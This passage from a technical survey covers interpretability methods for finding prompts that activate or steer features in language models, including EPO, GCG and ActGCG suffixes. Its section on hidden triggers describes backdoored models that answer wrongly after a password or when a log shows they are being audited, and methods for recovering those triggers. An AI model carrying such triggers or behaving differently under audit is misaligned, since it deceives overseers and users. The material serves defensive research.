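1. The search came close to the strongest possible input.
2. The strongest input reflects how the feature behaves on ordinary text.
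3. A reader can see which pattern in the prompt the feature responds to.

Any one of them can fail while the other two hold. Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases such as "for example", is a good test case because Thompson and colleagues had results from 60 runs of EPO.

### How close the search came

It is impossible to try every prompt, so a neuron's true maximum activation is unknown. A corpus provides a partial check. If any passage in it activates the neuron more than the optimised prompt does, the prompt search missed the maximum.

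For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 passages that activated it most strongly. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is about average for text of this length, EPO's prompts from 60 combined runs had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages. A single run might not have beaten the scan, since the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs.

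A prompt that falls short of the maximum activation is a problem only if it shows a different pattern. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" reached 7.34, well below the record of 10.16, but it contains the key phrase. A run that stops at 2.4 would probably miss the pattern, but the researcher could tell from corpus passages with much higher activations that another search was needed.

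Repeating the search helps find patterns that a single run would usually miss. It is less useful for finding patterns that activate the feature moderately, because a successful search replaces them with stronger ones. Thompson and colleagues note that their runs produced some variety because the searches got stuck in different local optima. A better search would therefore produce less variety.

### The "example" neuron and one that stayed unclear

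Besides "for example", the neuron responds to "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish word "ejemplo". The searches also found misspellings, such as "exmaple", and stacked phrases, such as "ie for example" and "so for eged example". These are the endings of some of the published prompts:

| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
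| "frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| "(For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| "%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |

A corpus scan would probably miss both the stacked phrases and the misspellings. The corpus is unlikely to contain a stacked phrase like "example f.ie.", because hardly anyone writes that. People do write misspellings like "exmaple", but a scan that keeps only the 64 strongest passages will discard them if enough correctly spelled passages score higher.

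Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more of them are present. The stacked prompts fit this idea, but the two strongest prompts end in ordinary wording. The neuron's activation on "so for example" reached 7.34 in one prompt and 10.13 in another, so the earlier tokens must matter too. Four of the published prompts, including the two strongest, contain "percent", "percentage" or "%". The neuron may respond partly to text about quantities, or this may be a coincidence. Replacing those tokens and rerunning the model would help show which.

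The label "example neuron" fits only the top of the range, since many unrelated prompts also reached activations of up to 5.

EPO found prompts that activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 more strongly than the best corpus passage did. The strongest prompts had little in common, however, so it remained unclear what the neuron responds to.

The researchers found that this neuron depends mostly on the last few tokens of the prompt, which is common in early layers. They tested each token by swapping in 32 replacements from the gradient's shortlist, one at a time, and measuring the activation. Suppose the original activation is 4. If the replacements at one position give activations from 0.2 to 3.9, the position matters, but at least one other token activates the neuron almost as strongly. If every replacement gives less than 0.5, the neuron probably activates strongly only with that exact token or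 a very similar one.

This test can underestimate a token's effect when another token in the prompt has the same effect. In a prompt that contains both "ie" and "for example", replacing "ie" might change little because "for example" is still there.

### What the strongest examples leave out

A neuron affects the rest of the model at every level of activation, because the network multiplies the neuron's fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron's activation exceeds 5 on one token in 10,000, averaging 7 on those tokens, and lies between 1 and 5 on one token in 100, averaging 2. Over a million tokens, the strong activations add up to 700 and the weaker ones to 20,000. An explanation of only the strong activations would cover about 3% of the total. The weaker activations may each have little effect, but a researcher cannot assume they have none.

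Top examples can also mislead when they all come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at its start marker, and treated each number as a neuron. The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets: among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs; among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates; and in novels, they described someone taking an object out of a bag, pocket or coat.

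To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set without knowing whether it held top examples or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special meaning, since an arbitrary direction is about as likely to show one.

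Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so when one sentence lies far along a direction, others like it tend to lie there too. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each supplies a different group of similar sentences.

Some patterns did hold more widely. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of each common word rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, although that is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

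Prompt search can find text outside a corpus, which Thompson and colleagues consider one of its advantages. But it can produce a similar illusion, because the eight prompts at the end of an EPO run are often variations on one phrase. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence of what the feature represents. Prompts from separate runs are more informative, especially if the runs began with different kinds of text.

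### Why the maximum cannot determine the rest

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, make a more general case against relying on extremes. Their subject is image models, but the logic does not depend on the kind of input. These two imaginary features have the same strongest and weakest inputs:

| Text | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| "for example" | 10 | 10 |
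| "i.e." | 8 | 1 |
| A recipe | 1 | 8 |
| A row of full stops | 0 | 0 |

If feature A responds to phrases that introduce examples and feature B responds strongly to recipes, but both respond most strongly to "for example", a perfect search would return that phrase for both. A researcher who saw only the optimised prompts could not tell the features apart.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem applies to broad classes of functions, including neural networks. Even if we know which inputs activate a feature most and least, and how strongly, we can't guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than the midpoint between the two activations. In the example, that means guessing 5 and being wrong by as much as 5. We also can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

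The theorem describes the worst case. A neuron that responds to "for example" may well respond to "e.g." too, because trained models tend to treat related phrases alike. But that expectation comes from experience with trained models, and the maximum itself is not evidence for it.

The obvious remedy is to look at weaker activations as well. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this on sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each latent from a set of examples, and the researchers scored how well another model could use the description to recognise what activates the latent. The descriptions scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activations than when they came only from the top. Showing more examples made little difference, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than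 their number.

A prompt search could also supply such examples if the researcher aimed for a chosen activation instead of the highest one. For the "example" neuron, a search with a target activation of 3 might find some of the other texts the neuron responds to. A simpler option is to keep the lower-activation prompts found during an ordinary search and combine them with corpus passages of similar activation.

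### How the model processes optimised inputs

An optimised input can activate the right feature for an unusual reason. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case by modifying an image classifier so that one of its units responded to feathers in photographs, but the optimised image for that unit showed a doughnut. They added a small classifier that detected whether the input was a photograph or an optimised image and switched the unit's behaviour to match. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

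They also did this without a classifier, by adding a component that stayed inactive unless a unit's activation exceeded anything photographs had produced, and then took over. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical optimised images, while accuracy on photographs did not change. This works because optimised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Unrestricted prompt searches can also exceed a feature's highest activation in a corpus, and the corpus provides no evidence about the feature in that range.

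These were deliberate manipulations, so Geirhos and colleagues then examined an ordinary classifier. For each category, such as cats, they compared the activations for its optimised image with those for photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs from the same category averaged 1 and two from different categories averaged 0. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for an optimised cat image were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for an aeroplane photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network.

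In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found a comparable difference in text. They used GCG to find prompts that make a model continue as it would after an ordinary prompt. For "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed", the search produced a prompt beginning "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete visor beamed". They studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they trained on children's stories.

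Melamed and colleagues found that optimised prompts used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts for the two models whose training data they could examine. They suggest that a model learns less about rare tokens, which may make those tokens give a stronger signal during the search. If so, a rare token in an activating prompt may be there because the model processes it oddly, not because it is part of the feature's meaning.

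Simple classifiers could also distinguish optimised prompts from ordinary ones by the activations at the last token, even when given only a few of the activation values. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions at the last token were similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again near the end. Two prompts can therefore produce similar outputs through different internal states.

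Optimised prompts produce different activations from ordinary ones, but this does not show that they work by a separate mechanism. Melamed and colleagues expected optimised prompts to depend on a more fragile set of activations. But when they set the activations that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt to zero, this disrupted ordinary prompts about as much as optimised ones in most layers.

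The study also has limited bearing on activation maximisation, because its searches matched the model's output without constraining its internal activations. A search for an activation constrains only that one internal quantity, so it could still produce an unusual state overall. To check for this, researchers can adapt the image test by comparing the earlier-layer activations of an optimised prompt with those of several corpus passages that activate the same feature. If the prompt's activations are no more similar to the passages' than those of unrelated text are, the prompt probably reaches the feature by an unusual route.

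Thompson and colleagues propose searching for prompts that activate the same feature through different parts of the model, to reveal several mechanisms instead of one. Even a prompt that nobody would write can help explain how the model computes a feature, but it is weaker evidence of what usually activates that feature.

### Recognising the pattern

Even when a prompt is representative, a reader may notice the wrong thing in it. People differ in how readily they see patterns. In the BERT study, one annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another found 23 in 40 sets. Some of this difference may come from which sets each person saw, but Bolukbasi and colleagues count annotator error as one cause of the illusion.

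Optimised prompts can also correct a mistaken reading of a feature. Graham and colleagues describe two such latents in ContextBench. The top corpus passages for one suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but prompts from EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with the names of famous people from the past. The other responds mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading. GPT-4o, working from that description, failed to activate the latent strongly, while the searches found specific text that did.

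These cases show how a strong prompt can improve a latent's description. If the prompt activates the latent more than the passages the description was based on, but does not fit the description, the description needs to change. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often existing descriptions are wrong.

Some prompts that look like tricks are informative too. In one ContextBench story about a politician's healthcare plan, the aim was to make the model describe the plan as "rash" instead of "sound". EPO's prompt mentioned shingles and a fever, which made the model predict "rash" in the medical sense. The prompt is useless as a story, but it shows that the score covers both meanings of the word. Graham and colleagues similarly argue that when a latent responds strongly to a particular word rather than to the concept behind it, that response is a fact about the latent.

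### Whether fluency helps

Graham and colleagues expect fluent prompts to reveal more about how a model works. They argue that such prompts are more likely to occur in real use and represent more general patterns. ContextBench assumes this from the start; it measures activation and fluency but does not test whether people learn more from fluent prompts.

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether fluency makes the pattern easier to recognise. Three people, including one of the researchers, rated prompts for 60 latents. Fifty were chosen from late layers of Gemma 2 2B, with extra weight on difficult ones, and the researchers added ten for which a search had beaten the best corpus passage. For each latent, the raters saw one prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty and one from ADAPT, in random order.

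A rating of 1 meant that the prompt had no discernible pattern, and 5 meant that the pattern was obvious and matched the corpus passages. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

GCG's prompts got higher ratings when they had higher activations, even though the search did nothing to keep them readable. The correlation was 0.645, so activation accounted for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Prompts with higher activations than the best corpus passage were nearly all easy to interpret, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. Adding a fluency penalty with a weight of 1 did not noticeably improve the ratings. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than those of either version of GCG.

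These results suggest that, at least for latents, finding a strongly activating prompt matters more than making it fluent. That makes sense if a latent responds to one word or topic, because the reader can spot that word or topic among gibberish. A latent that responds to an argument or a style of writing may need more coherent text.

However, the evidence against fluency is weaker than it looks. Activations in late layers of this model are often large, so a penalty weight of 1 may have had little effect on the search. ADAPT, whose prompts got the best ratings, also used a fluency penalty, with a weight that rose towards 3. Its prompts tended to have higher activations as well, so the effects of fluency and activation on the ratings cannot be separated.

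Before judging the prompts, the raters also saw the researchers' explanation of the latent and a set of top corpus passages. They were therefore rating how well a prompt illustrated a known pattern, which is easier than working out an unknown one. Only prompts that matched the passages could get the highest rating, so a prompt that exposed a mistake in the existing description, as in the two ContextBench cases, could have received a low rating.

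The disagreement stems partly from different aims. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether readers can recognise the pattern, while Graham and colleagues also care whether the prompt is typical of text the model will meet. Fluency could make a prompt more typical without making the pattern easier to recognise. A direct test would show people fluent and garbled prompts with equal activations, without any description, and ask them to predict which new passages activate the latent.

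### Testing an interpretation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised inputs to suggest interpretations, not to confirm them, and always alongside examples from a dataset. To confirm an interpretation, a researcher needs to test its predictions on text that wasn't used to form it. For the "example" neuron, a researcher might predict that "for instance" activates it, that "for ever" does not, and that the effect is the same in a recipe and a legal contract. Each prediction takes one forward pass to check.

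De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe each activating text as a sufficient condition for the activation. A forward pass on an optimised prompt therefore shows that the prompt activates the feature, but not which parts of it are necessary or what else would have the same effect. Changing one part of the prompt at a time tests which parts are necessary, and running the model on varied ordinary text can reveal what else activates the feature.

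Language models can automate much of this work. One model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions would be a natural way to compare optimised prompts with corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made such a comparison using texts from their trained generator. The texts activated 89% of latents, and for 30% they produced a higher activation than the best corpus passage, but they led to worse descriptions than corpus passages did.

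Such scores can be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the process for about 250 latents in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents, on a scale where 1 means each latent always keeps the same score.

When the second model had to predict the activation at every token, the agreement between latents' scores was about 0.86 for one language model and 0.93 for the other if only the wording of the descriptions changed. If the researchers instead drew a new random set of activating examples, agreement fell to about zero for both, so a latent that scored well with one set was no more likely than any other to score well with the next. The average score across all latents didn't reveal this because it stayed fairly stable.

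Changing the corpus also made a large difference. Some of that difference may be real, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the ten best-scoring latents overlapped less than chance would predict even between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore advise checking how stable the scores are before comparing methods. For a single feature, a better score with optimised prompts than with corpus passages means little until the researcher repeats the comparison with several sets of examples.

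## Prompts that move internal directions in order to change behaviour

A researcher may want to activate a feature to change what the model does, as well as to learn what the feature responds to. Suppose a direction distinguishes German text from English text. The researcher can search for prompts that activate it, then read them to understand the direction or add one to each question to get German replies. The second use relies on the direction causing the model to write German. If the model represents the language of its input along this direction but determines the language of its reply by other means, a prompt can activate the direction strongly and still get a reply in English.

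### Directions that detect and directions that cause

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens with the highest logits when the unembedding matrix is applied to the latent's direction. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of a token on the list.

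Arad and colleagues found that the same latent rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the model, and output scores in the last third. For example, a latent in layer 8 that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the model's text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write coherently about a girl's hair. A search that measures only activation can succeed on either kind of latent, so its success does not show whether the latent affects the output.

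Directions computed from contrasting prompts can have the same problem. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 2 chat model about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But when the researchers added the difference between the average activations for each kind to the model's activations, it made up answers more often. For output format, by contrast, a single direction distinguished replies wrapped in code-block markers from plain ones, and adding it removed the markers from every reply.

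One reason for the mismatch is that a good detector gives more weight to dimensions that vary little within each group of texts. Suppose texts with and without a concept differ on average by 2 along each of two dimensions, and the variance within each group is 1 along the first and 9 along the second. The difference between the averages is (2, 2). The best linear detector divides each difference by that dimension's variance, which gives (2, 0.22), a direction about 39 degrees away. The second dimension gets little weight because it is noisy, even though the concept changes both equally.

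Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference between the averages than those that worked best for detection, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) takes causal effect into account by restricting probes to parts of the activation space where interventions have a large effect. This improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

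The direct way to test whether a direction causes a behaviour is to add it to the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A prompt that activates the direction and changes the behaviour is weaker evidence, because a prompt changes much more than one direction. If a search for prompts that activate a German-detecting direction found "reply in German", the replies would change even if the direction had no effect on them.

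### ActGCG: a suffix that imitates steering

In an August 2026 thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar searched for a suffix that would have the same effect as a given steering vector. The method, ActGCG, uses GCG's token search but targets the activations the steering vector would have produced instead of a chosen reply. Once the search has finished, anyone can use the suffix without access to the model's internals.

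The procedure has three parts:

1. Build the steering vector. For German, Akar subtracted the model's average activations on English questions and answers from its average activations on German versions, separately at each of four layers.
2. Record the target. The program runs the model on a plain English prompt, adds the steering vectors at strength α, and stores the resulting activations.
3. Search for a suffix that, when added to the same prompt, brings the model's activations as close as possible to the stored ones.

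The program compares activations only at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's message and the reply. These tokens are the same for every prompt, and since they come after the suffix, the suffix can affect them. For a prompt x and a suffix s, the loss is

L(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_p ‖a_{ℓ,p}(x, s) − t_{ℓ,p}‖²

Here a_{ℓ,p} is the activation at layer ℓ and position p with the suffix in place, and t_{ℓ,p} is the stored target. The sums run over the four layers and the positions between the message and the reply.

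Matching a steered activation is a stricter goal than activation maximisation. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) without a suffix and steering would add (0, 4), so the target is (3, 5). A suffix that produces (3, 4) has a squared error of 1. A suffix that produces (9, 8) moves further in the steering direction, so a search for the highest dot product would rank it higher, but its squared error is 45. ActGCG penalises a suffix both for overshooting and for changing the activation in other directions.

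The loss will almost surely never reach zero, because Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt exactly reproduces steered activations. ActGCG can work only if an approximate match is enough to change the behaviour.

### The German test

Akar optimised a separate 20-token suffix for each of 30 English prompts, with α = 2. Each search ran for 250 steps and tested 512 candidates per step, 128,000 in total. A reply counted as German if a language-detection program identified it as German and it was not just repetition. For comparison, ordinary GCG searched for suffixes that would make the model begin its reply with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). The table gives the percentage of prompts that received a German reply.

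| Search | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG, aiming at the German opening | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| ActGCG, aiming at the steered activations | 86.7 | 96.7 |

Adding the steering vectors directly at the same positions produced German replies to 27 of the prompts (90%) on Gemma, which supports the causal premise. The suffixes, which imitated this intervention, did almost as well, with 26 German replies.

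The advantage over GCG is less certain. On Qwen it is only four prompts, and these runs used a single random seed. On Gemma it is much larger, but Akar tried only one German opening as GCG's target and notes that others might have worked better.

The choice of loss and positions both seem to matter. An earlier method, SSR, pushes the cosine between the activations and the steering vector toward a chosen value. On Gemma, it succeeded on 40% of prompts when it used only the last token before the reply, as originally designed, and on 53.3% when it used all the positions that ActGCG uses.

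Halving the steering strength to α = 1 lowered ActGCG's success rate on Gemma to 53.3%. Free embeddings still reached 96.7% with the same target. This weaker target can therefore produce German, but the token search did not get close enough to it. Doubling the strength may help because a suffix that gets only part of the way to a stronger target can still move the activations far enough to produce German.

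Akar also tried to turn the suffixes back into steering vectors by subtracting the activations without each suffix from those with it. Adding twice the average difference over the 30 prompts produced German replies to 80% of them. This is good evidence that the suffixes work at least partly through the activations ActGCG matches.

A suffix and a vector can still affect a whole text differently. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts change the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and that common steering methods do not reproduce this pattern. ActGCG constrains the activations only at the point just before the reply begins, but the model can keep attending to the suffix as it writes.

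### One suffix for many prompts and models

A suffix that works on only one prompt has little practical use, so Akar also optimised shared suffixes on 20 prompts and tested them on 30 others. These suffixes produced German replies to 73.3% of the new prompts on Gemma-2-2B, 80% on Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% on Llama-3.2-3B.

The suffixes transferred unevenly to other models. The suffix from Llama-3.2-3B worked for 95% of the 20 training prompts on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. On the same prompts, the Qwen3-1.7B suffix worked for 60% on Qwen3-4B, and the Gemma-2-2B suffix worked for only 5% on Gemma-2-9B.

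Rewriting the suffix during the search worked much better than rewriting it only at the end, with success on 96.7% of new prompts for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 70%. Halfway through the search, the program used GPT-5.5 to turn the current tokens into coherent text of the same length, then continued optimising from that text. The resulting suffix also worked on all 30 prompts when Akar moved it to Gemma-2-9B.

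The final loss was about the same with and without the rewriting, so a closer match to the target does not explain the improvement. The rewritten text may have expressed the request for German in words that other models also understand. If so, part of its success came from its ordinary meaning rather than from the activations the search was matching.

German replies are useful mainly as a test case, because success is easy to check and a person who wanted them would simply write "Please answer in German". Akar started some searches from this phrase instead of a row of x's. This made no difference on the Gemma and Llama models and slightly lowered success rates on the two Qwen models. The thesis also covers refusal, where steering itself was less reliable and suffixes only partially reproduced its effect. How well the method would work for other behaviours is unknown.

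### RESGA and SAEGA: prompts that point away from a trait

Some behaviours are harder to request in words than a particular output language. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to look for prompts that reduce three unwanted traits: sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), hallucination (stating falsehoods), and a preference for short-term rewards over better long-term outcomes.

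RESGA and SAEGA differ in how they compute the direction v for a trait. RESGA takes the difference between the model's average activations on examples with and without the trait. SAEGA first picks the 20 SAE latents whose average activations differ most between the two sets. It then adds up the directions that the SAE uses to detect these latents, weighting each by the difference in that latent's average activation.

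Both methods then search for a prompt t that maximises

f(t) = −(e(t) · v)/‖e(t)‖

where e(t) is the residual stream at the last token. Dividing by the length of e(t) means that only its angle to v matters, and the score is highest when the two point in opposite directions. EPO adds its usual fluency penalty. The researchers used eight-token prompts, a population of 100 and 1,000 iterations. During the search, the program attached each candidate to a changing batch of questions from the task and measured the activation after the combined text, so a prompt had to work on varied questions.

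Each test question had two possible answers, and the researchers counted the one the model gave the higher probability. The table shows the percentage of questions for which this was the unwanted answer. The steering column shows results from adding a difference-of-averages direction to the activations. GCG searched for prompts that improved the answers directly, and in ProTeGi, GPT-4o criticises and rewrites a prompt in ordinary language.

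| Trait and model | No prompt | Handwritten | Steering | GCG | ProTeGi | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0 | 72.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B | 82.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 71.5 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
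| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.0 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Hallucination, Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Short-term reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 | 52.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Short-term reward, Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.0 | 46.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Short-term reward, Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 34.5 | 38.5 |

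RESGA or SAEGA gave the best result in five of the nine rows. Their strongest result was for sycophancy on Llama and Qwen, which Saini and colleagues report fell from 79.24% to 49.90% on average. That average excludes Gemma, on which both methods did worse than GCG. For hallucination on Qwen, a handwritten instruction did better than all the automatic methods.

These figures may also make the prompts look somewhat better than they are. The researchers chose prompts by their performance on validation questions, and they say the reported results also come from validation data. If the questions were the same, some of the selected prompts will have done well by luck.

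The direction clearly helped the search, because sycophancy stayed close to its original level on all three models when Saini and colleagues replaced it with a random one. Yet on Qwen, adding a difference-of-averages direction to the activations reduced sycophancy only from 86% to 79%, while RESGA's prompt reduced it to 50.6%. Either the researchers chose a poor way to steer, or the prompt also affected the answers through something other than this direction. A direction can thus guide a search towards useful prompts even when adding it to the activations has little effect.

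### What a sycophancy score of 50% means

A lower score is better for hallucination and short-term rewards, but the ideal for sycophancy is 50%, which Saini and colleagues define as neither systematically agreeing nor disagreeing with the user. A score of 20% would mean that the model usually contradicted the user. f(t) continues to rise as the activation turns away from sycophancy, so it doesn't make the search stop at neutral.

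However, a model can score 50% without answering well. Suppose users favour answer A in half of the questions and answer B in the other half. A model that judges each question on its merits may agree with them about half the time, but so will a model that always answers B or picks at random.

There is some evidence of such a shortcut. In the sycophancy test, the answer that agreed with the user was often labelled A. Saini and colleagues found that some prompts, particularly RESGA's, contained the label of the other answer, including one with the fragment "apol al al b". Models tend to repeat tokens that have already appeared, so a "b" in the prompt makes the answer B more likely, whatever the question is about.

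SAEGA's prompts more often had effects related to the trait. They made words such as "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely. Even so, the purpose of most prompts was not clear from their wording. RESGA's prompt against sycophancy on Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". Starting the search from a sentence instead of random tokens produced more readable prompts. For example, the search changed "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully", which scored 71.15%, to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which scored 51.72%.

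A better test would compare answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this with incorrect suggestions and measures how much the model prefers the correct answer to the suggested one. The suggestion would not affect a model that always answered B, but that model would get many questions wrong even without the suggestion.

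### Searching for hidden triggers

A developer may also know the behaviour and want to find the text that causes it. Graham and colleagues included this task in ContextBench, using models with backdoors, that is, models trained to behave abnormally after a hidden trigger. Three of the models answered science questions incorrectly when the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The search had to find the password by maximising the logits of wrong answers.

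EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for GCG. Neither method found the two longer ones. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward until the whole password is in place. If "blooming" alone does not affect the answers, it earns no reward that would keep it in the prompt while the search looks for "flower". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so a search without intermediate rewards is very unlikely to find the right one.

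The searches found other ways to produce wrong answers. Some prompts added a new question before the real one, while others set a different task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". One prompt that began "Japanese women embody and project strength" worked for no obvious reason. A search based on outputs can therefore produce the behaviour without finding the trigger, as happened to every team in the 2023 Trojan detection contest.

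Another model was triggered by a situation instead of a fixed phrase, giving wrong answers when a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. To check whether EPO had found this trigger, the researchers mixed each EPO prompt with three genuine ones and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out. It picked the EPO prompt every time.

Graham and colleagues suspected that the output score was too indirect a target. They trained a linear probe to recognise the auditing trigger from the model's activations, then ran EPO with the probe's direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer incorrectly nearly 100% of the time. That figure measures how often the behaviour occurred, so it can't be compared with the 5.1% for recovering a password, but it suggests that EPO can find effective prompts for this model when it has a suitable target. A log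 entry that partly suggests an audit might move the activation towards the probe's direction, which would give the search the intermediate rewards it had lacked.

The drawback is that training the probe required labelled examples of the trigger. Someone who has such examples does not need a search to discover the trigger, although the search might find new variations of it.

Searching for a prompt that activates a direction requires a weaker causal assumption than steering with that direction. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch to French or German after a trigger, and finds that SAE latents that detect the trigger almost perfectly do not necessarily control the switch. Such a latent would be a poor steering vector but could still be a good search target, because if the search recovers the real trigger, the trigger will cause the behaviour through whatever mechanism the model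 learned.

Other researchers have tried to recover triggers without any examples of them. One scanner samples text from the model in the hope that the model has memorised the trigger from its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this idea on a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the behaviour.

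In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the search but used activations to correct its score. They studied models that classify text, including one that labelled any film review ending in "Tell me seriously" as positive. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards a positive label, "seriously" came 830th. Words such as "Effective" ranked higher because their ordinary meaning is positive.

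The researchers therefore added a penalty for tokens that moved the model's activations towards those of genuinely positive reviews. This penalises "Effective", which makes the model represent a review as more positive, but has less effect on "seriously", which changes the label without doing so. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. The method then builds longer triggers one token at a time. It needs a small set of ordinary labelled reviews but no examples of the trigger.

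*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies this method to four models. The method recovered "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 7 to 19 for the comparison method. ContextBench's failures on longer passwords therefore do not reflect a general limit on finding triggers of several tokens. In Li and colleagues' film-review model, "seriously" alone ranked in the top 3% by its effect on the label, so a search that adds one token at a time was rewarded for finding part of the trigger.

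## Language models trained to write activating prompts

EPO starts a new search for each feature and can't reuse information about the model from earlier searches. The alternative is to train one model to take any direction as input and write text that activates that direction. Most of the computation then happens once, during training, and each new direction takes only as long as generating a few texts.

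### Earlier generators for images and text

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a step towards this with images. They used a generator network G that turns a code y (a list of numbers) into a realistic picture. To find a picture for neuron h, they kept G fixed and looked for the code that maximises

Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

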